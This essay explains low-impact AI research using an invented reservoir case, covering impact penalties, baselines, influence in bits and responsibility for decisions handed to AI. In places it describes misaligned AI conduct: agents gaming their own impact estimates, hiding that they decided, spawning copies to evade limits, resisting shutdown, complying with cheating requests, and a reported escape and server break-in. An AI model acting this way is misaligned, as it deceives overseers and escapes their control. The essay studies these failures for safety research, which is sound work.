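# What a low-impact AI should do when people hand it a consequential decision

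## What a low-impact AI is, and why a handed-over decision is a problem for it

A low-impact AI is designed to do its task while changing the rest of the world as little as possible. The idea comes from AI safety research, where people worry about what a very capable system might do in pursuit of a harmless-sounding goal. It exists mostly as mathematical proposals, a few of which researchers have tested on software agents.

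People who want a low-impact AI usually also want it to leave important choices to humans. Both wishes normally require the AI to keep away from big decisions, but they can conflict in a handover, when the people who hold a decision give it to the AI to make. After a handover, the AI can no longer stay out of the matter, because doing nothing also has a result, which may be large.

### A penalty instead of a list

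*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) starts from goals such as filtering the spam from one account or curing one person's cancer. A weak AI would pursue these in the way everyone expects. A very powerful one could satisfy the first goal as worded by shutting down the internet, and the second by killing the patient and destroying every cell in her body.

The usual fix is to add conditions: don't kill anyone, don't imprison anyone, don't make people less free. The list has to grow as the AI's power grows, and whoever writes it must think of each harm before the AI causes it. Armstrong and Levinstein instead propose an AI that hardly changes anything, since it would also avoid the harms that nobody remembered to forbid. In *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, Naiff and Goel (2023) illustrate this hope with a puzzle from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky: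 get an AI to put two strawberries on a plate, identical down to the cell, and do nothing else. Making the strawberries would take abilities far beyond current technology, and low-impact research tries to define what "nothing else" means.

Armstrong and Levinstein write the AI's overall goal as

U = u − μR

where u is the score for the task, R is a penalty that grows with the AI's impact, and μ (mu) is a weight that fixes how much the penalty counts against the task. Impact needs something to compare with, and they use the world in which nobody ever managed to switch the AI on, which is one choice of baseline among several. They also put a ceiling on u, low enough for the AI to get near it without much trouble, and no ceiling on R. Suppose u runs from 0 to 1 and doing nothing scores 0 on both u and R. Then no plan can earn more than 1 for the task, and any plan with μR above 1 loses to doing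 nothing. Without the ceiling, the AI could always pay for more disruption with more paperclips.

R measures how much changes, and in its simple forms it doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the example of a chemical plant whose AI is penalised for the total mass of waste. The AI will favour the reaction with the least waste, even if that waste is mostly toxic and another reaction gives off only harmless gas. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) similarly notes that the baseline in this literature is a reference for measuring and restraining the agent, not a standard for how well things turn out. So the penalty doesn't help an AI decide which option is right.

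### Setting the weight

If μ is too high, the AI does nothing, and if it is too low, the penalty no longer restrains the AI. Armstrong and Levinstein consider it unsafe to start with a very large μ and lower it in steps until the AI does something useful. The AI might do nothing for a million steps, and the next step might skip the useful range and land in the dangerous one. Lindner and colleagues agree that, for any fixed step size, the tuning may jump from inaction to unsafe behaviour.

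Worse, there may be no useful range. Once people can see that the AI has done something, they will report and comment on it, and the news alone might affect economic policy or the future development of AI. If the AI can foresee these effects, they all count as impact. Armstrong and Levinstein write that in this situation "the AI must either do nothing, or have a large impact."

Suppose, for example, that a careful plan has u = 0.5 and a penalty of R = 1, while a reckless plan has u = 1 and R = 6. The AI chooses the careful plan for any μ between 0.1 and 0.5, so the designers have a decent range to aim for. Now suppose the public will notice either plan, which adds 9 to both penalties and raises them to R = 10 for the careful plan and R = 15 for the reckless one. As μ falls, the AI begins to prefer the reckless plan to doing nothing at about 0.067. It would not prefer the careful plan to doing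 nothing until μ fell below 0.05, and by then the reckless plan is well ahead, so no value of μ makes the AI choose the careful plan.

Later work improves the tuning. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes a method that raises the weight after each bad outcome and lowers it after each harmless one, which holds the long-run rate of bad outcomes to a chosen target. The method requires many decisions with feedback on each, so it doesn't help someone who has only one decision to make.

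Armstrong and Levinstein wanted their AI to do useful work, so they also looked for ways to allow a particular large effect. In their example, an asteroid is heading for Earth and a laser could deflect it. A single low-impact AI would not aim the laser if asked, because a saved Earth differs enormously from the world without the AI. Their solution is to have two AIs compute one coordinate each, with each AI considering only the case in which the other is off. They also consider exempting the AI's message from the penalty altogether, but warn that the message can then be very dangerous.

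Neither device helps much with a handover. The two-AI arrangement works because people had already decided they wanted the asteroid deflected, but in a handover people have left that kind of decision open. Exempting the AI's choice from the penalty would remove the restraint on the act that matters most.

### The reservoir case

In an invented case, the board of a reservoir must decide by midnight whether to open a spillway. Opening it will certainly flood farmland. Keeping it closed carries a small risk that the dam will fail, and a town lies below the dam. If nobody acts, the spillway stays closed. Without the AI, the board would have opened it with probability 0.7, but tonight the board tells the AI to choose.

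A low-impact AI would naturally take the null action, which means doing nothing or the closest it can come to that. Here the null action guarantees that the spillway stays closed, whereas without the AI the probability of that was only 0.3. Opening the spillway also changes the odds, raising the probability that it opens from 0.7 to 1. The procedure of starting with a large μ and lowering it assumes that when μ is large enough, the AI does nothing and the world goes on as if the AI were not there. In the reservoir case, no value of μ gives that result.

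This is because the world in which the AI is off now differs from the world in which it is on and silent. If the AI is off, the board argues and votes, but if it is on and silent, the board has stopped deliberating because it thinks the AI is handling the decision. Lindner and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an AI takes over a car that a human was driving safely enough on a highway and then does nothing.

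R, as Armstrong and Levinstein define it, compares whole worlds and does not sort the differences by who caused them. The board acted freely and may well be to blame for this, but the AI still has to count it. Armstrong and Levinstein anticipated a version of the problem. They suggest keeping the AI in a sealed box, so that people cannot see whether it is active and any visible impact must come from its decisions, not from its mere existence. That does not fit a board that hands the AI a decision, because the board knows the AI is there and is relying on it.

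### Advising, carrying out, choosing

The board asked the AI to choose for it. It could have asked for less, either by requesting advice or by voting and having the AI carry out its choice.

Suppose people ask the AI for advice, such as an estimate of the chance that the dam holds. The AI may get this badly wrong, but a group of people still has to consider the estimate before anyone operates the spillway. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) contrasts a chatbot's bad answer, which the user can notice and discard before anything outside the conversation changes, with an agent's bad action, whose effects persist.

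By that standard, carrying out the board's choice is riskier than advising. If the board votes to open the spillway and the AI opens the wrong gate, the release can't be undone. But the board has made the decision, and the AI or anyone else can check the work against the board's instruction. The AI's impact is also small in the relevant sense, because without it a technician would have opened the spillway on the same vote. The asteroid case is different because nobody else could have deflected the asteroid.

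When people tell an AI to "choose for us", they take away the vote it was supposed to defer to. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) presents a formal scheme of deference that depends heavily on the human overseer. It replaces the single weight μ with five ranked objectives, weighted so far apart that a lower one can never outweigh a higher one. Deference comes first, low impact fourth and the task last. In the basic model, the agent proposes an action and waits for a human to either let it go ahead or switch the agent off. The human cannot reply "you decide". The proof that people end up no worse off also assumes a vigilant human, one who switches the agent off whenever the proposed action looks worse than stopping. A board that approves whatever the AI proposes still follows the procedure but does not meet this assumption.

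In practice the line between advice and choice is blurry. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a paper on how people use language models, rates disempowerment as moderate when users keep asking the AI what to do, typically three or more times in a conversation, and get specific instructions instead of help thinking the choice through. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 language models on such requests. In each of 500 tests, a simulated user asked the model to make an important life decision, said they would act on the answer, and gave a reason why the model should decide, such as stress. The average score for leaving the decision with the user was 39.2%, with Anthropic's models at 59.5% and xAI's at 17.8%. The responses typically expressed hesitation but still recommended a course of action.

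These were ordinary assistants with no impact penalty, and another language model graded them, so the scores are weak evidence about how a low-impact AI would behave. The typical reply is still relevant to such an AI, because even a reluctant recommendation settles the matter if the user has promised to do whatever the model recommends.

There is also a theoretical reason for the blur. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) draws on the established result that, under standard conditions, a person will adopt an expert's probabilities on learning them if and only if she would willingly let that expert make her decisions. A board that would believe whatever the AI told it about the dam therefore seems to lose nothing by skipping the vote. But the result concerns beliefs. How much flooded farmland is worth a small cut in the risk to a town is a question of values, and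 the AI may weigh the two differently from the board. A handover also removes the board's vote, whereas members who vote on the AI's advice can still be asked to explain their votes.

So the board has asked for advice if, after the AI answers, a person who could reject that answer will still choose between open and closed. Otherwise it has handed the decision over, whatever it called the request.

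### Six policies and two questions

That leaves the AI with a few hours and a decision that it was never supposed to make. Six policies are open to it:

- It can refuse, and do nothing more about the spillway.
- It can hand the choice back to the board while there is still time to vote.
- It can apply a default, meaning the option that takes effect if nobody makes a fresh choice.
- It can work out what the board would have decided and do that, which is known as substituted judgement.
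- It can choose at random, with odds that may or may not match the board's 0.7.
- It can accept any option that passes a set threshold instead of seeking the best one, which is known as satisficing.

The first question for each policy is how strongly the outcome depends on the AI's leaning, the option it would pick on its own judgement. This dependence is separate from the AI's impact. An AI that always refuses leaves the spillway closed whichever way it leans, so its leaning has no effect, but the odds of the spillway opening are still far from what they would have been without the AI.

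The other question is whether, if the fields flood or the dam fails, the farmers or townspeople can ask someone to explain the decision, judge that person for it, and make them put it right. Under some of the six policies, that person is a board member. Under others, there may be nobody who can fairly take the blame, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

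## Measuring how much the system sways the outcome

Comparing the policies requires separate measures of impact and influence. Researchers have worked on measuring impact for a decade, and most of the problems they found involve choosing the baseline. Measuring influence requires a different tool, from information theory.

### Counting outcomes instead of atoms

Every action moves atoms, and those changes spread. If an AI counted each displaced atom as impact, all its options would score about equally badly. The web article *low impact* points out that a penalty at its maximum for every action can't affect which action the AI picks, so the AI behaves as though it had no penalty.

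Armstrong and Levinstein get round this by describing the world coarsely. They would choose millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange, and treat two worlds as the same if they agree on all of them. Write V for one full set of values, X for the AI being on and ¬X for its being off. The penalty is then

R = max over V of |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

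R is the largest gap, across all possible sets of values, between a set's probability with the AI on and its probability with the AI off. The AI estimates both probabilities itself, so nobody has to measure the actual values, such as those for the air in Dhaka.

Using probabilities keeps R small when the AI affects an outcome in a way it could not have predicted. In one of their examples, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who votes for Alice partly because he got apricots instead of biscuits, and Alice wins by that one vote. The breakfast changed the election, but the AI could not have predicted this. Its estimate of Alice's chances is about the same with or without the breakfast, so R stays small.

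The measure depends heavily on which quantities the designers choose. Naiff and Goel repeat Armstrong's argument about an AI that tracks large objects and calculates that its actions have nudged the Earth slightly, which will shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Killing everyone would be a trivial change compared with displacing that much mass. The designers therefore have to pick quantities that people care about, which brings back some of the human values that a low-impact AI was supposed to do without. Taking the maximum gap also has a weakness. With billions of quantities, any exact combination is so improbable that an AI could change a great many of them without creating a large gap for any single combination. Armstrong and Levinstein allow for "softer" versions of the maximum, and adding up the gaps would catch such changes.

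The reservoir case avoids these problems because it has one quantity with two values, the spillway being either open or closed by midnight. If the chance of one rises, the chance of the other falls by the same amount, so R is the change in the probability that the spillway opens.

### What the AI is compared with

Researchers after Armstrong and Levinstein mostly worked with software agents in small simulated grids. There it was easier to compare the agent with one that is present but does nothing than with a world in which it was never switched on. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) assumes that doing nothing for a step has the same effect as being off for that step. The assumption is harmless on a grid, but it fails when a board is waiting for the AI's answer.

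Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines, and two of them gave the agent bad habits.

The *starting state* baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. Eating the sushi would change the world from its starting state, so the agent takes the dish off the belt, even though the agent would not have caused that change.

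*Inaction from the start* compares the present with how things would have gone if the agent had done nothing all along. The person eats the sushi in both worlds, so the agent leaves it alone. Now suppose the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent is rewarded for taking it off. The vase breaks in the comparison world, so an intact vase counts as impact for as long as it survives. The agent therefore takes the vase off, collects its reward and puts the vase back, which researchers call offsetting.

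*Stepwise inaction* compares the present with a world in which the agent took all the same actions except the latest one. Once the agent has rescued the vase, the rescued vase is part of the baseline, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back.

The penalties caused the bad behaviour. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98 out of 1 on the vase test, while several penalties that used inaction from the start as their baseline brought the score down to 0. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights for each penalty and kept the best, so a badly chosen weight doesn't explain the low scores. They designed these tiny tests to expose such faults, so the results show that the faults can happen but give little evidence of how often they would.

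A baseline also needs a measure of distance from it. An older measure asked only whether the agent could still get back to the baseline state. If it couldn't, it paid the maximum, so an agent that had broken one vase might as well break a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues proposed *relative reachability* instead:

d = average over all states s of max(reach(baseline, s) − reach(now, s), 0)

Here reach(x, s) is 1 if the agent is at s, decreases with the time it would take to get there from x, and is 0 if the agent can't get there. The agent incurs a penalty for each state that it could have reached from the baseline but now can't reach, or can reach only more slowly. In another test, the agent had to push a box out of its way. Both possible pushes were irreversible, but pushing the box into a corner made many more states unreachable. With the older measure, the agent pushed the box into the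 corner under every baseline, while with relative reachability it took the slightly longer, safer route. A generalisation called attainable utility preservation is based on how well the agent could pursue a range of goals, and Overman and Bayati build on that version.

Relative reachability adds little in the reservoir case. Suppose that after midnight nobody can turn either outcome into the other. If the spillway ends up as it would have in the baseline, d is 0. If not, the agent has lost one of the two states, and d is ½ whichever outcome occurred. The measure also needs a definite baseline state, but the board's vote was uncertain. Lindner and colleagues recommend comparing probabilities, as Armstrong and Levinstein do, but knew of no working method that did so in 2021.

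### Delayed effects and the motive to undo

Stepwise inaction seems to do best on those tests, but it handles delayed effects badly. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, a moment later the vase will break whether or not the agent does anything more, so the baseline includes the breakage. The usual fix is to simulate what would follow from the action and from inaction, with the agent doing nothing further in either case, and to penalize the agent immediately for the predicted breakage.

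*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) shows that this repair is incomplete. In its example, an agent has to open the front door to go to the store, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it, so it has no reason to close it. If the outcome is instead compared with inaction from the start, where the door is never opened and the vase stays standing, closing the door reduces the penalty. The paper therefore recommends comparing with inaction from the start, which reverses the group's preference of two years earlier.

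This makes offsetting a problem again, because a baseline that gives the agent a reason to close the door also gives it a reason to put the rescued vase back on the belt. *Low impact* describes a much worse case, in which an AI cures cancer and then acts to keep the yearly number of deaths where it would have been without the cure. Krakovna and colleagues suggested rewarding the agent for as long as its task stays done, so that it would lose reward by undoing the task. Lindner and colleagues object that such an agent keeps receiving reward after it has finished, and so has a reason to resist being turned off. They consider offsetting unsolved.

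When people hand the AI a decision, its motive to undo its effects gains a particular target, the news that an AI decided. If the AI opens the spillway, people will learn this news, which would not exist in the world without the AI. If the tracked quantities include the news, an AI with the never-switched-on baseline can lower its penalty by hiding that it decided.

### The baseline selects the policy

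Armstrong and Levinstein describe a related effect with messages. If the box would be silent without the AI, then any coherent message from it reveals that the AI is on and may count as a large impact. They consider having something else in the box, such as a human, a chatbot or a random selection of internet messages, supply a message when the AI is off. If a human or a chatbot fills that role, a low-impact AI is motivated to imitate that human or chatbot perfectly and do nothing more.

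They regard this as an obstacle because they want useful advice. They get around it by letting the AI alter the chance of one specified success. Suppose the AI picks one stock out of a thousand, and a random draw picks one if the AI is off. Without the AI, the announcement "that stock beat all the others" has a probability of 1/1000. The AI may raise this chance, provided that the resulting world otherwise resembles one in which the random draw got lucky.

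They don't discuss handed-over decisions, but their formula extends to them easily. Let b be the probability that the spillway opens in the baseline, and p the probability that the AI gives it. Then R = |p − b|, which is zero only when p equals b. An AI with no preference between the options will therefore reproduce whatever the baseline contains:

| What happens in the baseline | b | Impact of opening | Impact of leaving it closed | Lowest-impact policy |
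|---|---|---|---|---|
| The board votes | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Imitate the board |
| A random message picks one of the two | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Send a random message |
| Nothing, and the spillway stays closed | 0 | 1 | 0 | Stay silent |

With the board in the baseline, a coin weighted 70:30 would also give R = 0, as long as the spillway is the only quantity that counts. The coin stops working once the AI tracks anything connected with the vote. Suppose the board would open the spillway exactly when heavy rain is forecast, which has a probability of 0.7. The combination of a heavy-rain forecast and an open spillway then has a probability of 0.7 in the baseline but only 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 with the coin, so R rises to 0.21. An AI that predicts the board's vote and follows it keeps R at zero. The AI has to imitate the board more closely as the penalty covers more detail.

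An AI that does have a preference behaves in an all-or-nothing way. Suppose it values opening the spillway over keeping it closed by an amount g, on the same scale as its task score. If it raises the probability of opening from b to p, it gains g(p − b) and incurs a penalty of μ(p − b), where μ is the weight on the penalty. If μ is larger than g, the AI leaves the probability at the baseline, b. If μ is smaller, it raises the probability to 1. No value of μ makes it push the board's odds only slightly in the direction it favours.

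An instruction to minimise impact does not settle what the AI does after a handover. A heavy penalty holds the AI to the baseline, so the choice of baseline determines its behaviour. *RLVP* (2026) offers a loose parallel from training, though its penalty was for breaking rules rather than for impact. When its agents received that penalty and no reward for the task, they settled into useless behaviour that broke no rules and so incurred no penalty, and success at the task fell to zero in every run.

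The literature gives little help in choosing a baseline. In 2020 Krakovna and colleagues left the choice outside their scope, and they intended the baseline to represent what happens by default, which isn't necessarily safe. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* mentions Kosoy's proposal to compare an agent that can pass the decision to a human at every step with one that always does. The proposal is meant for measuring performance, but as a baseline for impact it would favour giving the reservoir decision back to the board.

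### Influence in bits

An AI that always leaves the spillway closed has an impact of 0.7. An AI that weighs the farmland against the town and decides in favour of the farmland also has an impact of 0.7, though in this case its own judgement determines the outcome.

Mutual information can separate the two. Let L be the AI's leaning and O the outcome. Then

influence = I(L; O) = H(O) − H(O | L)

H(O) is the uncertainty about the outcome in bits, which is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. H(O | L) is the average uncertainty left once someone knows the AI's leaning. The difference between the two is how much the leaning reveals about the outcome.

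Political scientists have used the same tool on voters. *Voting power* (2010) distinguishes a voter's "informativeness", the average amount by which this voter's vote alone reduces uncertainty about the outcome, from "control", the average uncertainty that remains after everyone else has voted. Influence as defined here is informativeness, with the AI's leaning in place of the vote.

A leaning can predict an outcome without causing it. If the AI and the board would both favour opening the spillway in heavy rain, the AI's leaning would help predict the board's vote even if nobody had consulted the AI. To exclude this, we can suppose that a fair coin sets the AI's leaning, independently of the weather and the board. Any remaining dependence between the leaning and the outcome must then come from what the AI does. With a fair coin, an AI that fully controls a choice between two options also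 scores 1 bit, the maximum. If it instead leaned towards opening nine times in ten, it would score only 0.47 bits even with full control, because people could usually guess the outcome in advance.

Now suppose the AI makes the decision itself. If it leans towards opening, the spillway opens for certain, and the impact is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. If it leans towards closed, the impact is 0.7. The average is 0.5. Before anyone knows the leaning, the outcome is as uncertain as a fair coin flip, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Afterwards the outcome is certain, so the influence is 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

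The average impact would be 0.5 whatever the board's odds had been, because the two impacts, 1 − b and b, always add up to 1. The average for this policy therefore carries no information about the board. An observer who doesn't know the AI's leaning would also calculate a different impact than the AI would. To the observer, the spillway opens with probability 0.5, against 0.7 without the AI, so the impact is only 0.2. If the board's own odds had been even, the observer would find no impact, even though the AI's leaning would still decide whether the spillway opens.

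Influence can fall between 0 and 1 bit. Suppose a careless crew carries out the AI's choice nine times in ten and does the opposite otherwise. Knowing the AI's choice then leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the outcome, so the influence is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

A related quantity, *empowerment*, is the highest mutual information the agent could achieve between its actions and the future state. In the reservoir case it is 1 bit under every policy, because the AI could always open the spillway or leave it closed. Influence measures how much the AI uses that power to follow its leaning under a particular policy.

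### Designers, estimates and copies

Neither number reflects who designed the policy. Suppose an engineer has programmed the AI to open the spillway whenever a board hands it the decision. The AI's leaning has no effect, so its influence is 0 bits, and its impact is a modest 0.3. But the engineer has decided the matter for every board that uses the system. Another work on elections, also titled *Voting Power*, notes that differences in influence can come from agenda rights and vetoes as well as from the weight of votes. Whoever framed the question as "open or closed", leaving out a partial release, also affected the outcome in a way neither number measures.

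Impact also depends on the AI's own estimate of the baseline. Naiff and Goel warn that an agent which computes its own impact has an incentive to alter its model of the world until its plans look harmless. An AI that favours opening the spillway gets a lower impact score if it believes the board would probably have opened it anyway. At b = 0.95, the impact of opening falls from 0.3 to 0.05. The board can't easily correct the estimate, because the vote never took place.

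Several AIs can have a large effect together while each calculates a small one for itself. *low impact* credits Armstrong with the example of two AIs that back each other up. Suppose there are two copies at the reservoir, both leaning towards opening the spillway and each ready to act if the other fails. Each copy reasons that the other would open the spillway without it, so it calculates its own impact as zero. But if neither copy were there, the board would vote, so their joint impact is 0.3. The two measures of voting power also differ here. Either copy's leaning still reveals the outcome, so its informativeness is 1 bit, but its control is zero once the other copy has chosen. An agent could build the second copy itself. Naiff and Goel note that an agent can get round a limit on its own power by creating another agent that the limit doesn't cover.

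Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist. They call this a patch, and it works for the two copies. If each calculates as though the other were off, each compares itself with the board's vote and gets 0.3.

It does not work for copies spread over many places. Suppose a thousand reservoirs each have a board that would open its spillway with probability 0.7, independently of the others. About 700 would open, and there would be almost no chance of all thousand opening. Now suppose every board uses a copy of an AI that matches the 0.7 exactly, but all the copies draw the same random number. Each spillway still opens with probability 0.7, so each copy has no impact on its own reservoir. But all thousand now open on the same night with probability 0.7, so the joint impact is 0.7. The patch makes this harder to detect, because a copy that ignores the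 others finds an impact of zero. If it took the other 999 into account, it would find an impact of 0.21, since replacing it with an independent board would break the link between its spillway and the rest.

Measuring influence in bits also doesn't show the scale of the problem. If the thousand copies make the decisions themselves and all lean the same way, that shared leaning determines the outcome at a thousand spillways, but its influence on all of them together is still 1 bit.

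## Who answers for a decision handed to a machine

Impact and influence measure what an AI does to an outcome, but they don't tell the people affected whom to complain to. Suppose the board hands over the decision, the AI opens the spillway, and a farmer with flooded fields wants to know who answers for it. She is really asking three things:

- Who made the choice? (the *choice test*)
- Who can give the reasons for it? (the *reasons test*)
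- Whom can others punish for it, or force to repair the harm? (the *consequences test*)

An arrangement passes a test only if the answer is a person. The Philosophical Disquisitions podcast episode *Is There A Techno-Responsibility Gap?* lists a similar set of tests as attribution, answerability and accountability. Here, "accountability" covers all three.

If the board votes, its members pass every test. If it gives the decision to a senior engineer, she makes the choice, can explain it and may lose her job over it. The farmers can still blame the board for picking her.

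With an AI, each test becomes harder to pass. The board handed the decision over, but no person chose to flood the fields. Members can explain why they trusted the AI, but they may not be able to explain why it opened the spillway. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem inside companies. When a bank employee refuses a loan, an auditor can normally ask that employee why. If a machine refused it using rules it learned from data, the auditor may be unable to read those rules or find the reasons in the records. A current language model will write out reasons on request, but the board would still need some way to check that those reasons produced the choice.

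In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026) points out that the threat of consequences affects a human operator before she acts, because a bad decision can damage her future. Engineers can retrain an AI or shut it down, but it has no career or professional standing to lose, so the consequences fall on the people and institutions around it. DeBardeleben doubts that giving an AI something to lose would be safer, since a system that valued its own future might resist shutdown or hide its defects. Those traits would be especially bad in a low-impact AI.

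The consequences test also has two parts, compensation and blame, and one can be met without the other. An insurance fund could pay the farmer for her lost crop even if there were nobody to blame for the loss.

### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the responsibility gap in 2004. Danaher (2022) recounts his argument in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*. People used to trace a machine's errors to its designers or operators, who controlled how it worked, but they have less control over a machine that learns from its own experience. Matthias concluded that society must either accept that such machines will do things for which nobody can be held responsible, or give up the machines and their conveniences.

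Many philosophers think they can close the responsibility gap. Sven Nyholm, for example, compares people who direct a machine to managers, who can be responsible for what their staff do without controlling each action. Daniel Tigard denies that there is a gap. He argues that either we can trace responsibility to a human or, if the machine is not a fit target for blame, we are wrong to demand someone to blame. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, argue that much of this debate repeats older disputes about responsibility, especially about how much weight to give reactions such as resentment.

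The reservoir case is easier than Matthias's in one respect. The board knew it was giving up a decision and roughly what might follow, whereas the designers in Matthias's case could not foresee what their machine would learn to do. If the handover was careless, the farmers can fairly blame the board for it, but no person weighed their fields against the town and chose between them.

DeBardeleben discusses a July 2026 case in which an OpenAI system escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days, and no human had directed each step. But OpenAI had told the system to pursue advanced hacking, had reduced its tendency to refuse, and had relied on containment that failed. DeBardeleben objects to the phrase "went rogue" because it draws attention away from those decisions.

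The opposite mistake is to blame a person who had little control. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person's position a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Danaher cites her example of automated driving, where the car's user, who had no say in the design, may be blamed for an accident instead of the company behind it. In 2019, the legal scholar Karen Yeung extended the idea to people who supervise automated systems. They may be reluctant to step in, have only partial control, and are convenient scapegoats.

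Suppose the board hands the decision to the AI and gives a night technician the job of watching it and a switch that stops the gates. She lets the AI's choice stand, and the dam fails. An inquiry can dismiss her, so someone faces consequences, but she didn't make the choice and doesn't know the reasons for it.

| Arrangement | Who made the choice | Who can give reasons | Who can face consequences |
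|---|---|---|---|
| The board votes | The board | The board | The board |
| The board gives the decision to an engineer | The engineer | The engineer | The engineer, and the board for picking her |
| The board gives the decision to an AI | No person | The board, but only for the handover | The board, for the handover |
| The same, with a technician watching | No person | The board, but only for the handover | Probably the technician, perhaps the board |

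### Whom people actually blame

The table shows whom the farmers could blame, but in practice they might let the board off. *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) tested whether people escape punishment by delegating. Groups of four students in Zurich divided 20 points, each worth 3 Swiss francs. Player A could choose a fair split of 5 points each, or an unfair one that gave A and B 9 points each and the two receivers 1 each. A could also pass the decision to B, who then had to make it. One receiver, drawn at random, could then spend a point to take up to seven points in total from the other players. All the receivers said in advance what they would do in each situation. This version had 144 players, and another 404 students played versions without delegation, without punishment or without either.

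When A delegated and B chose the unfair split, the receivers punished mainly B and hardly punished A, even though A had made the same profit and had knowingly given the decision to someone who stood to gain from unfairness. Players in A's position seem to have expected this, because they delegated three times as often when the receivers could punish as when they couldn't.

About 40% of the Bs who received the decision chose the unfair split, so an A who delegated could expect 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 5 = 6.6 points before any punishment, compared with 5 for being fair. Delegating was the most profitable option, which means the receivers must have taken more than 2.4 points on average from an A who made the unfair choice directly. When another 96 students played ten rounds each, the receivers never learned to punish A more for delegating, and the As delegated more often as the rounds went on.

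In another version with 132 students, A could delegate only to a computerised die, which chose the unfair split with probability 0.4. Some of the blame shifted to chance, but less than had shifted to a person.

Like the die, an AI gains nothing from the outcome and doesn't suffer from a penalty, but like B, it appears to weigh the options. A board might therefore escape less blame by handing a decision to an AI than by handing it to an engineer, but this is a guess because the experiment didn't include an AI.

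Bartling and Fischbacher also proposed a measure of each player's responsibility, based on how much the player's action changed the probability of the unfair split. It predicted punishment better than models based on dislike of inequality or on returning kindness for kindness. The measure resembles the impact penalty R, except that it divides the change among the people who caused it. If the AI is known to favour opening the spillway, the board makes opening almost certain by handing it the decision, so the measure leaves most of the responsibility with the board.

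Other experiments fit the main result. Bartling and Fischbacher cite one by Coffman (2011), in which a player could either keep money from the recipient directly or take money from an intermediary. Observers punished players less for using the intermediary, even when the intermediary had nothing left to share. In another experiment, by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), delegation led to more unfair outcomes.

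Blame doesn't always shift, however. In Garofalo and Rott's *Shifting Blame?*, decision makers chose the split and sometimes had a spokesperson announce it. When blame could be shifted, receivers punished both the decision maker and the spokesperson more often and more heavily for unfair splits that the spokesperson announced. A board that votes to flood the fields and has the AI break the news could likewise be punished more than if it had announced the decision itself.

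### Vague instructions

People who delegate to a machine can also choose how explicit to make their instructions. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, gave 597 people in the United States a task that made cheating easy. Each participant saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for every point reported, so reporting a six every time paid best. One group reported the rolls themselves. The other three had a simple program report for them, and each of these groups instructed it in a different way.

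| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| They wrote a rule for each possible roll | About 75% |
| They chose one of three sets of example reports to train the program | About 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues suggest that people avoid cheating partly to avoid seeing themselves as cheats. Someone who writes "if the roll is 1, report 6" knows she is cheating, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit leaves the program to determine the false reports. The drop from 95% to 75% surprised the researchers because the rules were explicit.

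The figure for the dial is less striking than it looks, because only one of the seven settings counted as honest and a person choosing at random would have been honest about 14% of the time. Köbis and colleagues also analysed the size of the reported rolls and got the same main results, but careless settings would raise the reported rolls too. The training examples give stronger evidence. A random choice among the three sets would be honest 33% of the time, so participants there leaned towards honesty, but much less than people who reported for themselves.

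A second study had 801 new participants. One group again reported the rolls themselves, but the roughly 600 people in the other three groups could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were very similar to those in the first study. This repetition is useful, though the same team ran both studies.

"You decide" is vaguer than any of these instructions. A board that wants to protect the town without being seen voting to flood farms could hand the decision to an AI it expects to open the spillway. In a supplementary study, participants chose an agent after seeing its past reports. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. Anyone applying the choice test should therefore ask what the board knew about the AI. If the members could predict its answer, they made the choice when they handed over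 the decision, even if the AI's leaning had no influence on the result.

Handing a decision to a machine also removes a person who might have objected. Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents in a die task. Participants asked each kind of agent to cheat about equally often. Three of the four language models carried out 98% of the requests for full cheating, and the fourth carried out 79%. A second comparison used a tax-evasion task, in which unreported income reduced a donation to the Red Cross. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of requests for full cheating, although they lost money by refusing. The models carried out about 95% in the die task and 60% in the tax task.

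The models date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones may behave differently. An explicit ban at the end of the user's instructions reduced cheating the most, but someone has to write a separate ban for each task. Cheating at dice is also clearly wrong, whereas reasonable people could disagree about whether to open the spillway. The experiments are evidence that delegation makes it easier to avoid responsibility for a choice, but they don't show that boards would hand over decisions for bad motives.

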